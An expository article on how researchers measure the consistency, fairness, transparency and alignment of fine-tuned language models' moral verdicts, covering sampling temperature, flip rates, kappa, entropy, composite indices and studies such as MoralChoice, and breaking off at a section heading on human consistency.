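# Measuring the consistency, fairness, transparency and alignment of a fine-tuned model's ethical judgements

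## What a fine-tuned model's ethical judgement is, and the four properties measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, preferences or rewards. If a user describes a quarrel with a flatmate and asks who was in the wrong, a fine-tuned model gives what reads like a moral judgement, with a verdict such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and usually some reasons for it. Researchers can measure this output without settling whether anything like a moral belief lies behind it. They measure its consistency, fairness and transparency, and its alignment with the values that the developers intended.

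Research testing the ethical competence of language models is young. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found 69 such papers from 2020 to mid-2025, and the number was doubling about every 14 months. All but one of the papers had models give verdicts.

### From probabilities to a verdict

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is known as sampling. The token joins the text, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

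$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model can answer only A or B, and A has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, which is odds of four to one. At temperature 0.5 the odds rise to sixteen to one, and the model answers A in about 94 runs out of 100. At temperature 2 the odds fall to two to one, and it answers A in about 67 runs out of 100. At temperature 0 the software picks the most likely token each time. A tester who runs the prompt once cannot tell whether the model would almost always give that answer or happened to give it on that run.

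Temperature 0 does not quite guarantee identical answers. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that a server processes many users' requests in batches, the batch size varies with load, and this slightly changes the results of the arithmetic. When two verdicts are nearly tied, that slight change can alter which one the model gives. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to five models three times each, with three of the models at temperature 0. The verdict varied between runs on zero to seven of the scenarios, depending on the model and its settings, and some variation appeared even at temperature 0. Testers also cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

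How much temperature affects answers to moral questions depends on the model. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested models on a scenario in which they could commit insider trading, with 300 samples at each temperature. Changing the temperature moved one model's violation rate by as much as 48 percentage points, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every setting. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that four models favoured at three temperatures and found no significant difference, but a total over thousands of scenarios can stay the same even when individual verdicts change. The most likely explanation for the contrast is that temperature can only spread out a distribution that the model already has, a point made in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret words such as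 "only" and "even". Temperature therefore has little effect when nearly all the probability is on one answer. For the same reason, a hundred runs of one model can't replace a survey of a hundred people, because the variation in a survey comes from differences between the people.

The form of the question also matters. In a forced-choice test, the model must pick from a fixed list. The prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) allows only the letters A and B and forbids answers that begin with "I cannot". Testers have a practical reason to limit the options. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) removed the middle option, "Balanced", because every model in a pilot chose it every time it was offered.

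Forced choices are easy to count, but they may not resemble what a user would read. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. When the prompt told the models to assign blame, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When the prompt contained only the post, the figure was 9.2%, and about a fifth of the answers to unedited posts contained no verdict. Some of that gap may come from how the free answers were classified, since another model had to sort them into five categories and two human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of a sample.

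Free-text answers can still give a clear verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave models a dilemma with two courses of action and asked for a decision in their own words. The models committed to one course in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and two families of models used as transcribers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. In the Reddit study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's bare prompt mostly drew support and practical advice, probably because it didn't include a request. Answer length may also matter. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found only a weak correlation between the values implied by small models' short answers and those in their long arguments on the same dilemmas.

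Testers can also read the probabilities directly instead of sampling, so that one call gives the split that would otherwise take dozens of runs to estimate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers four courses of action labelled A to D, records the probability of the answer letter at the first position of the reply, and repeats this with the options rotated through all four orders. The two methods can agree well. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), curves computed from the probabilities matched the results of 50 repeated samples at each of three temperatures.

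But many companies do not release these probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, could not get them for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tested. The first token can also mislead. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token reading would score as A. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token and the written answer often differ, and that the mismatch is worst in models heavily fine-tuned on conversation or safety data.

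### Three ways of fine-tuning on ethics

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it, whereas a prompt does not. The starting model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under study, usually already has values from earlier training. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists the training of 22 models. One of the smaller ones, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, had already been trained on more than 10 million examples of instructions and human preferences. A researcher who adds a few thousand moral examples is therefore adjusting values that came from someone else's training. The target values are those the researcher wants the model to match, and each method of fine-tuning takes them from a different source.

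The simplest method is imitation, in which developers collect dilemmas with answers attached and train the model to make those answers more probable. The target values are then the labels, which in practice reflect the views of whoever supplied them. Labels can also come from a formula. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computed its labels from an economic formula in which one number sets the balance between self-interest and a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted alike, and then trained GPT-4o on the resulting decisions. The formula defines the target exactly. Labels from a crowd are less precise, because a single label doesn't show how divided the crowd was.

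Training on preferences starts with an annotator marking the better of two replies to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores any reply, and then adjust the language model so its replies score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) observes that these methods all ultimately depend on human labels, or on models that simulate them. Developers can also have a model make the comparisons using a written set of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The target values are whatever guided the choices, and they are harder to isolate than a label because an annotator may prefer a reply for its verdict, its tone or its length.

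The third method is reinforcement learning against a reward that the developers design themselves. The model produces several replies, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. (RLHF also uses reinforcement learning, but learns its reward from people's choices.) *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded reasoning in line with a chosen ethical framework, such as utilitarianism. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) instead rewarded the quality of the argument. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from a classic novel, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders and rated which argument was better made. Nobody specified which verdict was right, so a separate test is needed to check whether the model's verdicts agree with anyone's moral views.

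### Verdict, reasons and conduct

People often conflate a model's verdict, stated reasons and conduct when they discuss its ethics. The verdict is the model's answer to a dilemma. The stated reasons are the text it gives to support that answer. Conduct is what the model does when software lets it act, for instance by placing a trade or sending an email.

A model's stated reasons can change without its verdict changing. Madur's prompt asked for a verdict, two or three sentences of reasoning and a label from a list of ethical frameworks in one reply. Switching on the models' reasoning mode changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and the framework label on 9% to 19%. A model's conduct is even further removed from its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues stress that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. *Do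 Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* includes a question about whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move. The question is about an action, but the reply is still a verdict because the model does not carry out the action.

With that settled, the four properties can have short definitions.

- Consistency: the verdict stays the same when the wording of a dilemma changes and its moral facts do not.
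- Fairness: the verdict does not depend on which group a person belongs to where membership has no moral bearing on the case.
- Transparency: the reasons that the model states are the ones that in fact produced the verdict.
- Alignment: the verdicts agree with the target values.

None of the four properties measures conduct, and researchers have studied them unevenly. In Snoswell and colleagues' survey, 52 of the 69 papers compared verdicts with a reference answer and 28 looked at consistency. Thirty-three asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the verdicts were actually based on them.

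### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company wants a model that advises people on everyday conflicts. Its starting model is a general chat model, which it fine-tunes by imitation on 20,000 conflicts from an advice forum, each labelled with the forum's majority verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". To test the model, the company shows 100 new dilemmas to a panel of 50 people. The panel's majority answers "acceptable" on 60 dilemmas and "unacceptable" on 40, and the company adopts these answers as its target values. Because the panel is a different group from the forum's users, the model could reproduce the forum's verdicts perfectly and still miss the target. Each test prompt asks for a one-word verdict followed by a reason of one or two sentences, and the company runs every prompt at temperature 0.7.

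One of the 100 dilemmas concerns a woman called Lena. On the original version, 36 of the 50 panel members answer "unacceptable".

| Version | Text | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Lena shares a flat with a student from Norway. He has paid his share of the rent late three months in a row. Lena reports this to the landlord without speaking to him first. Is what she did acceptable? | |
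| Rewording | For three months running, the Norwegian student who shares Lena's flat has been late with his part of the rent. Lena does not raise it with him before she reports it to the landlord. Was that acceptable? | Stay the same |
| Group swap | As in the original, but the student is from Nigeria. | Stay the same |
| Changed moral fact | As in the original, but Lena reports it only after he has twice refused to discuss it with her. | Move towards "acceptable" |

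The last row matters as much as the two above it, because a model that answered "unacceptable" to every prompt would pass the rewording and group-swap tests and fail only the changed-fact test.

Sorting edits into these rows takes judgement. The student's nationality has no bearing on whether Lena should have spoken to him, but his age might, if he were seventeen and living away from home for the first time. Rewording can also add facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 of their edited posts, and both agreed that every one kept the core conflict. The researchers still treat one family of edits separately because it adds a remark to the story, such as the narrator's admission that "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way". If the verdict then turns against the narrator, we can't tell from that change alone whether the model responded sensibly to evidence of a habit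 or reacted to the confessional tone.

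## Conceptual arguments: what a metric must show before it deserves its name

Suppose the company rewords all 100 of its dilemmas and the model changes its verdict on four. Its flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after a stated change to the prompt, is then 4%. Whether that makes the model's ethical judgements consistent is a question about construct validity, the degree to which a metric measures the property in its name.

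Researchers check construct validity partly by comparing metrics. Two metrics of the same property should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. For example, a model that keeps its verdicts when testers substitute synonyms should mostly keep them when testers reorder the sentences. Metrics of different properties should be able to differ, which is called discriminant validity. If a consistency score and an alignment score always rose and fell together across models, we couldn't tell whether they measured two properties or one.

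Agreement between two metrics means less when both draw on the same material. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, examined 45 datasets and found that 27 belong to chains in which one dataset supplies material for another. Most of these go back to three collections, ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, whose creators relied mainly on Reddit posts and paid crowdworkers. A model that scores well on two such benchmarks may therefore have been tested twice on much the same material.

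A metric can also cover too little of its subject. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* objects to scores based on one wording because testers want to know how a model decides across all the wordings it will receive in use. In its tests of nine models, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. *Position* (2026) finds that evaluations have also neglected moral norms, concentrating instead on whether models share people's moral priorities.

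### Four imaginary models

In this thought experiment, the company tests four imaginary models on its dilemmas. We know exactly how each one reaches its verdicts, so we can see when a metric wrongly indicates that it has some property.

- The constant model always answers "unacceptable".
- The copying model gives whatever answer most of the panel would give to that version of the dilemma.
- The random model ignores the prompt and gives either answer with equal probability.
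- The rationalising model answers "unacceptable" if the story opens with a person's name and "acceptable" if it doesn't. It then writes a thoughtful defence of that verdict.

Only the rationalising model gives reasons. Half of the stories open with a name, and this has no connection with how the panel voted.

| Metric | Constant | Copying | Random | Rationalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when the identical prompt runs again | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
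| Same verdict after rewording | Pass | Pass if the panel's majority holds | Fail | Fail if the opening changes |
| Verdict responds to a changed moral fact | Fail | Pass if the panel's majority responds | Fail | Fail |
| Same verdict after a group swap | Pass | Pass if the panel treats the groups alike | Fail | Pass |
| Equal average verdicts for two groups | Pass | Pass if the panel treats the groups alike | Pass | Pass |
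| Raw agreement with the panel's majority | 40% | 100% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0 | 1 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Spread of answers matches the panel's | Fail | Fail | Fail, except on evenly split dilemmas | Fail |
| Readers find the stated reasons convincing | No reasons | No reasons | No reasons | Pass |
| The stated reasons produced the verdict | No reasons | No reasons | No reasons | Fail |

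Raw agreement puts the random model above the constant one, although neither takes any notice of the dilemma. With 60 "unacceptable" majorities instead of 40, the constant model would come out ahead. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each answer. For the constant model both are 0.4, and for the random model both are about 0.5, so each model scores about zero.

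The rationalising model is harder to detect. The original story about Lena begins with her name, so the model answers "unacceptable", agrees with the panel, and may add that she should have spoken to her flatmate first. The reworded story begins "For three months running", and the verdict flips. But the model would have passed if the testers had reworded only the later sentences. Real models respond to cues that are hardly more relevant. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* changed the labels of the answer options in dilemmas about unavoidable car crashes, and this was enough to change the models' apparent moral preferences.

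The copying model passes nearly every test. On Lena's case it answers "unacceptable" every time, although 14 of the 50 panel members disagreed. Only a metric that compares the full spread of answers would penalise this. The model is also exactly as fair as the panel. Whether it deserves its high scores depends on how good the majority's answers are.

### Reasonable disagreement

Most researchers accept some such standard. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that 75% used a reference answer, 48% asked for justifications and 41% looked at consistency. Only 15% assessed reasonableness, meaning whether a verdict falls within acceptable bounds even if it doesn't match a particular answer. The researchers searched three academic databases between March and July 2025, with some help from AI search tools. They kept papers that tested models empirically, read the full texts, and followed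 citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They left out some papers that dealt narrowly with alignment, so the share using a reference answer may be higher in the wider literature.

Snoswell and colleagues think a single correct answer is usually unattainable. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity. Researchers who want one answer from a divided group have to combine its judgements. Different methods of doing so give different results, with no neutral way to choose between them, and the combined judgements may contradict each other.

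A small example shows how that last problem arises. Three people consider two claims about Lena: that she had a duty to speak to her flatmate first, and that three late payments do not cancel such a duty. Anyone who accepts both claims should answer "unacceptable".

| | Duty to speak first | Late payments don't cancel it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Unacceptable |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | Acceptable |
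| Person 3 | No | Yes | Acceptable |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |

Each person is consistent, but most people accept each claim, and most reject the verdict that follows from the two together. A model trained on the majority's principles would therefore reach a different verdict from a model trained on the majority's verdicts, and one could argue that either model represents the group.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They say that no research has yet addressed the first criterion, which is hard to reconcile with their own count of ten papers on reasonableness.

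The best reply to their argument is that people almost all agree about some cases. If 49 of 50 people say it was wrong to read a flatmate's diary aloud at a party, a model that answers "acceptable" has made a mistake by any ordinary standard. Snoswell and colleagues allow for this by exempting "extreme cases" from their claim. But such cases may not tell us much about how models differ. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgements where people largely agreed, but failed to capture the range of views where people were more divided.

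Even near-consensus doesn't make an answer true. Clausen and colleagues recommend that researchers report "agreement" with people instead of "accuracy". They also criticise ETHICS because its makers said it represented philosophical theories such as utilitarianism, but left crowdworkers to put them into practice. The company could respect these objections by scoring the model against the majority only where, say, at least 45 of the 50 panel members agree, and comparing the spread of answers everywhere else. Lena's case, at 36 of 50, would fall into the second group. The company would still have to choose the cut-off, and some panel members might answer differently if asked again.

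### Performance and competence

High agreement with people also doesn't explain why a model answers as it does. In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguished moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a co-author, explained to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that a model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs and is competent if it bases those outputs on morally relevant considerations.

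*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. The distinction helps explain why fluent speakers make slips. With language models, the concern is instead that a model might perform well without the competence we would assume in a person.

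Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for competence. A model may be reproducing moral commentary from its training text, so they want cases it can't have seen, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Moral judgement also depends on many facts at once, so they want testers to vary relevant and irrelevant facts separately. For example, a lie to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Finally, norms differ between cultures, and they suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require an international effort.

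There is already some evidence that tidy test cases make models look better than they are. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models did better than lay people on standard short cases, but several did worse when the relevant facts were buried in irrelevant detail. Snoswell and colleagues report that all but one of the papers they surveyed used cases in which someone had already picked out the facts that matter.

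Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, defines competence as reliable behaviour and does not require the right inner process. A system is competent if it consistently acts roughly as a moral person would, responds to correction and can give people satisfactory reasons. Brophy accepts that a model may construct those reasons after the verdict, and would judge them as public justifications without asking what caused the verdict. By this standard, the rationalising model's reasons could be perfectly good, but its behaviour would still fail if someone changed the opening of a story.

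The disagreement is therefore largely about how much behaviour anyone can test. The process behind a model's judgements makes a practical difference mainly because testers can't cover every situation that matters. May and his co-authors argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Snoswell and colleagues add that a justification has value only if the model would give the same considerations weight in similar cases. That seems right for an advice model, because users will take its reasons as a guide to their next decision, and a convincing reason that had no part in the verdict would mislead them.

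### Metrics that need no correct answer

Clausen and colleagues suggest measuring consistency and certainty to avoid the dispute over correct answers. If moving a sentence changes the verdict, the model isn't reliably applying any moral view, whichever view is right. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether models notice morally relevant facts. It compares a model's answers to paired versions that should not differ morally. This avoids using a second model to mark the answers, since that model's moral sensitivity would also need testing.

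Certainty concerns how far a model favours one answer when the same prompt runs many times. Normalised entropy measures the reverse, the spread of the answers:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i}{\log k}$$

Here k is the number of options and p_i is the share of runs that gave option i. H is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the answers divide evenly. An 80 to 20 split between two options gives 0.72, so H can be high even when most runs agree.

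*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* goes furthest in this direction. It had models make three simulated decisions, such as whether to answer a customer's question about data policies or send a link. It varied the wording and the seriousness of the case, ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times, and calculated four scores. The scores concern simulated actions, but they can be calculated the same way for verdicts.

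- Stability, S, is high if the model chooses the action at the same rate under all five wordings.
- Monotonicity, M, is high if that rate moves in only one direction, or stays put, as the case becomes more serious.
- Decisiveness, D, is the average of 1 − 4p(1 − p) over the levels of seriousness, where p is the rate. It is 1 if the model always makes the same choice and 0 if it splits evenly.
- Pareto viability, P, uses extra versions in which everyone involved prefers one option and the authorities permit it. If the model picks that option in a share c of runs, P is 2c − 1.

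The overall score is their geometric mean:

$$C = \left(S \cdot M \cdot D \cdot \max(0, P)\right)^{1/4}$$

If the constant model took the action every time, it would score 1 on S, M and D. The extra versions favour the action half the time, so c would be 0.5 and P would be 0, which would make the overall score 0. A model that ignores every moral fact can therefore get a perfect score on the three measures that need no correct answer. Only P penalises it, and P depends on a correct answer, which the paper acknowledges is its one normative commitment.

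The results for real models show a milder version of the problem. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer the information and Kimi K2.6 usually sent the link, yet their scores were nearly the same (0.81 and 0.80), as they should be under a neutral measure. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also insisted on giving the information after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors, and its P was only 0.43. The paper concedes that training models to raise these scores could push them towards rigid rule-following, and advises against using the scores as a reward. Brophy similarly objects to demands for strict consistency, because some variation may reflect sensitivity to context.

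Certainty has a similar limit. A model that answers "unacceptable" on every run of Lena's case is more certain than one that does so on 72% of runs, but it is not clearly better, because only 72% of the panel judged the case unacceptable. These metrics also require some moral judgement, which is needed to sort the edits. They are most useful for ruling models out. A high flip rate on well-checked rewordings is strong evidence against a model, but a model with almost any moral outlook, or none, could have a low flip rate.

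### One word for several measures

Researchers use "consistency" to mean several things. Snoswell and colleagues classify a paper under consistency if it compares verdicts across similar scenarios or repeated queries. Repeating an identical prompt shows how random the answers are, and changing the prompt shows what they are sensitive to. An article from FASPE, a professional ethics fellowship program, uses "ethical consistency" to mean keeping the same stance when the wording or point of view changes, or when the user pushes back. SaGE, a metric of moral consistency, compares the reasons a model gives across rewordings.

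Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Ethics Benchmark*, mean something else again. They adapted questions from two established surveys of human values and a set of moral dilemmas, and measured whether a model gave similar scores to different questions that they considered related:

$$ECM = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j)} \frac{|S_i - S_j|}{S_{max}}$$

Here m is the number of related pairs, S_i and S_j are the model's scores on the two questions in a pair, and S_max is the largest possible difference. If a model rated the wrongness of lying to a friend at 5 out of 5 and of lying to a stranger at 3, that pair alone would give 0.6. The metric counts this difference as inconsistency, though many people would defend it. A model that answered 3 to everything would score a perfect 1, unless some of the questions ran in the opposite direction. Later in the same paper, Jiao and colleagues also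 report "consistency scores" that instead measure stability over several rounds with slightly altered prompts.

These measures can give opposite results. The rationalising model is perfectly consistent when the prompt stays the same but inconsistent when the prompt's opening changes. The random model changes its verdict on about half of all rewordings, yet its S would be close to 1 because it chooses each option about half the time under every wording. Metrics that share a name therefore may not have convergent validity, and a claim that a model is "consistent" means little unless the testers say what they changed.

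The term "moral competence" has the same problem. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used a test by the psychologist Georg Lind that presents two dilemmas with 12 statements each. The test is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. A high score on that test, a high C and competence in Haas and colleagues' sense are three separate properties, and a claim about one is not a claim about the others.

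### What a single index loses

Jiao and colleagues also combine their results into a single score. They scored five models, all since superseded, out of 100 on reasoning, value consistency, the handling of dilemmas and agreement with human moral foundations, then took the plain average of the four.

| Model | Moral foundations | Reasoning | Value consistency | Dilemmas | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
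| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 86.1 |

The two models tie, although DeepSeek-V3 is 4.4 points ahead on reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 3.2 points ahead on value consistency. The tie depends on weighting the properties equally, and the average hides the fact that this is a decision about which properties matter. DeepSeek-V3 leads by 86.7 to 85.8 if reasoning counts double, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by 86.2 to 85.6 if value consistency does.

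It is also unclear whether the four scores measure four different properties. Across the five models, the correlation between the moral foundations score and the value consistency score is 0.99, and it is still 0.96 without Llama 3.1, which came last on every measure. The two properties may be distinct, with better models doing better on both, and five models are too few to tell. But these results provide no evidence of discriminant validity, and if the two scores do measure the same property, the composite counts it twice.

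An average also lets a high score on one property make up for failure on another. Suppose the company gave the constant model 100 for consistency, 100 for fairness, 40 for alignment and 0 for transparency. Its index would be 60, the same as for a model that scored 60 on each. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* prevents this within a scenario by using a geometric mean, which is zero if any component is zero. But it then takes an ordinary average across its three scenarios, so a high score in one can still make up for a low score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 0.61 overall from scores of 0.99 on a chemical spill, 0.64 on a sales decision and 0.21 on the data-policy question. The paper recommends publishing the separate results alongside any total.

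Disagreement between people can disappear in the same way. *Governing AI through character*, a sociological study of Anthropic's public documents, uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied moral views and disputes into a portable principle, label or score. Compression makes training and evaluation possible, because developers can rank examples and count behaviours, but it also limits which objections people can still raise. A table of votes shows that 14 panel members thought Lena had done nothing wrong, but readers can't see this once the company has reduced the panel to a majority answer and averaged the model's agreement into an index.

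## Rewording experiments: whether the verdict stays the same

To test carefully whether a model's verdicts stay the same after rewording, testers first write the rewordings and check that the moral facts are unchanged, since a different verdict may be a sensible response to a different story. They then run the original prompt more than once to see how much the verdict varies without rewording, because a flip may also be due to chance. Finally, they run the rewordings under the same settings and compare the verdicts.

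### Writing and checking the rewordings

People can reword a few dozen dilemmas by hand, but for thousands they usually use another language model. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had GPT-4 write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including rewordings and translations. Two of the researchers then read the English rewordings. Among 657 cases on controversial topics, they found three that changed the meaning, all slightly. For example, one version asked whether the government should provide undocumented immigrants with a path to citizenship, and another asked whether it was the government's responsibility to offer one. A person could answer yes to the first and no to the second without being inconsistent.

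Edits to longer stories are harder to check. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit posts, the two reviewers agreed that all 100 edited posts kept the core conflict, and both gave 94 of them an overall pass. But one reviewer saw unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in eight, and only one post was in both groups. If careful readers disagree about what else an edit changed, testers will struggle to say which of the resulting changes in verdict are mistakes.

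### Counting flips

Suppose the company has checked its 100 rewordings and runs both versions of each dilemma through a model that is much harsher than the panel. The flip rate is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[v_i \neq v'_i]$$

Here N is the number of dilemmas, v_i is the verdict on the original version of dilemma i, and v'_i is the verdict on the reworded version. The bracket counts 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. These are the invented results:

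| | Reworded: "unacceptable" | Reworded: "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "unacceptable" | 83 | 7 |
| Original: "acceptable" | 7 | 3 |

The flip rate is 14% and the raw agreement is 86%. The model answers "unacceptable" to 90 dilemmas under each wording, so the totals alone would show no change.

An agreement of 86% sounds high, but a model this harsh would agree with itself most of the time by luck. If its verdicts on the two wordings had nothing to do with each other, both would be "unacceptable" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both "acceptable" in 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is

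$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22$$

In the table, seventeen dilemmas got the answer "acceptable" at least once, but only three got it both times, which is why kappa is so low.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of verdicts. With the same 14 flips but the other 86 dilemmas split evenly between the two verdicts, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. Kappa can be zero even when agreement is almost complete. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reviewers agreed on whether the edit had changed the intended feature in 98 of 100 posts, but their kappa was 0.00 because one of them answered "yes" every time. So it is best to report kappa with the flip rate and the full table.

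Some of the company's 14 flips would have happened without any rewording. To find out how many, the company runs both versions of every dilemma a second time, and 6% of the verdicts change. This is the repeat disagreement. For a single prompt, it is the probability that two runs give different verdicts:

$$R = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

Here, p_k is the share of runs that give verdict k, as in the formula for normalised entropy. R and normalised entropy measure the same spread on different scales. If there are two possible verdicts and nine runs in ten give the same one, R is 18% and normalised entropy is 0.47.

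Subtracting 6% from 14% leaves 8 percentage points that the rewording seems to explain. With two possible verdicts, this difference has an exact meaning. Let p be the probability of "unacceptable" under the original wording of a dilemma and q the probability under the new one. Then

$$\left[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\right] - \left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2$$

The first bracket is the chance of a flip, and the second is the repeat disagreement averaged over the two wordings. The 8 points are therefore an estimate of the average squared change in probability. They could come from eight dilemmas on which the verdict reverses completely, or from 16 on which the chance of "unacceptable" falls from 85% to 15%. The company would have to run each dilemma many times to distinguish these two cases.

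The formula works only if the company repeats both wordings. Suppose a model is evenly split on the original version of a dilemma but always answers "unacceptable" to the reworded one. Its answers to the two versions will differ half the time, and so will its answers to two runs of the original. If the company repeated only the original, it would subtract 50% from 50% and wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference.

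The difference is also imprecise because there are only 100 dilemmas. If we treat the two counts as independent, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero. Even a precise difference would show only that the wording affects the verdict. We would still need the check of the rewordings to judge whether the model should have ignored the change.

### Separating uncertainty from sensitivity to wording

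Much of this method comes from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a survey for language models called MoralChoice. Each scenario offers two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of running them over. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better. In one, a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life. The researchers gave each model every scenario in six forms, using three templates with the actions in both orders. The templates ask the model to pick a letter, repeat the chosen action or compare the two actions. At temperature 1, the researchers drew ten answers per form for the high-ambiguity scenarios and five for the low-ambiguity ones.

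They then separated two reasons why a model might look undecided. The first measure, QF-E, is the average entropy of the model's answers within a single question form. The second, question-form consistency, measures how much the answers differ between forms:

$$\text{QF-C} = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} KL(p_z \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

Here Z is the set of question forms, p_z is the distribution of the model's answers under form z, and p̄ is the average of these distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one distribution is from another. These definitions make the entropy of p̄, which represents the model's overall uncertainty, equal to QF-E + (1 − QF-C).

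Two models can each choose the first action half the time overall and still get different scores. Suppose one always chooses it under three of the forms and never under the other three. Its QF-E is 0 because its answer never varies within a form, and its QF-C is 0 because its choice depends entirely on the form. If the other model splits evenly under every form, both of its scores are 1. The entropy of the pooled answers would be the same for both models.

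The pooled figure also depends on the testers' choices. Scherrer and colleagues point out that no one knows how often users would ask in each form, so the weights have to be chosen. They weighted all six forms equally and left out invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer under some form, they recorded an even split, which makes a refusal look like indecision.

They tested 28 models that are now dated, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, and found that most chose the sensible action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. A few large commercial models had definite preferences even in the ambiguous cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused the templates and found that changing the type of question made answers to the ambiguous scenarios much less consistent. Newer models are more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* put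 a selection of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models in the same six forms, and 19 of them usually favoured the action that followed the moral rule.

### How consistent people are

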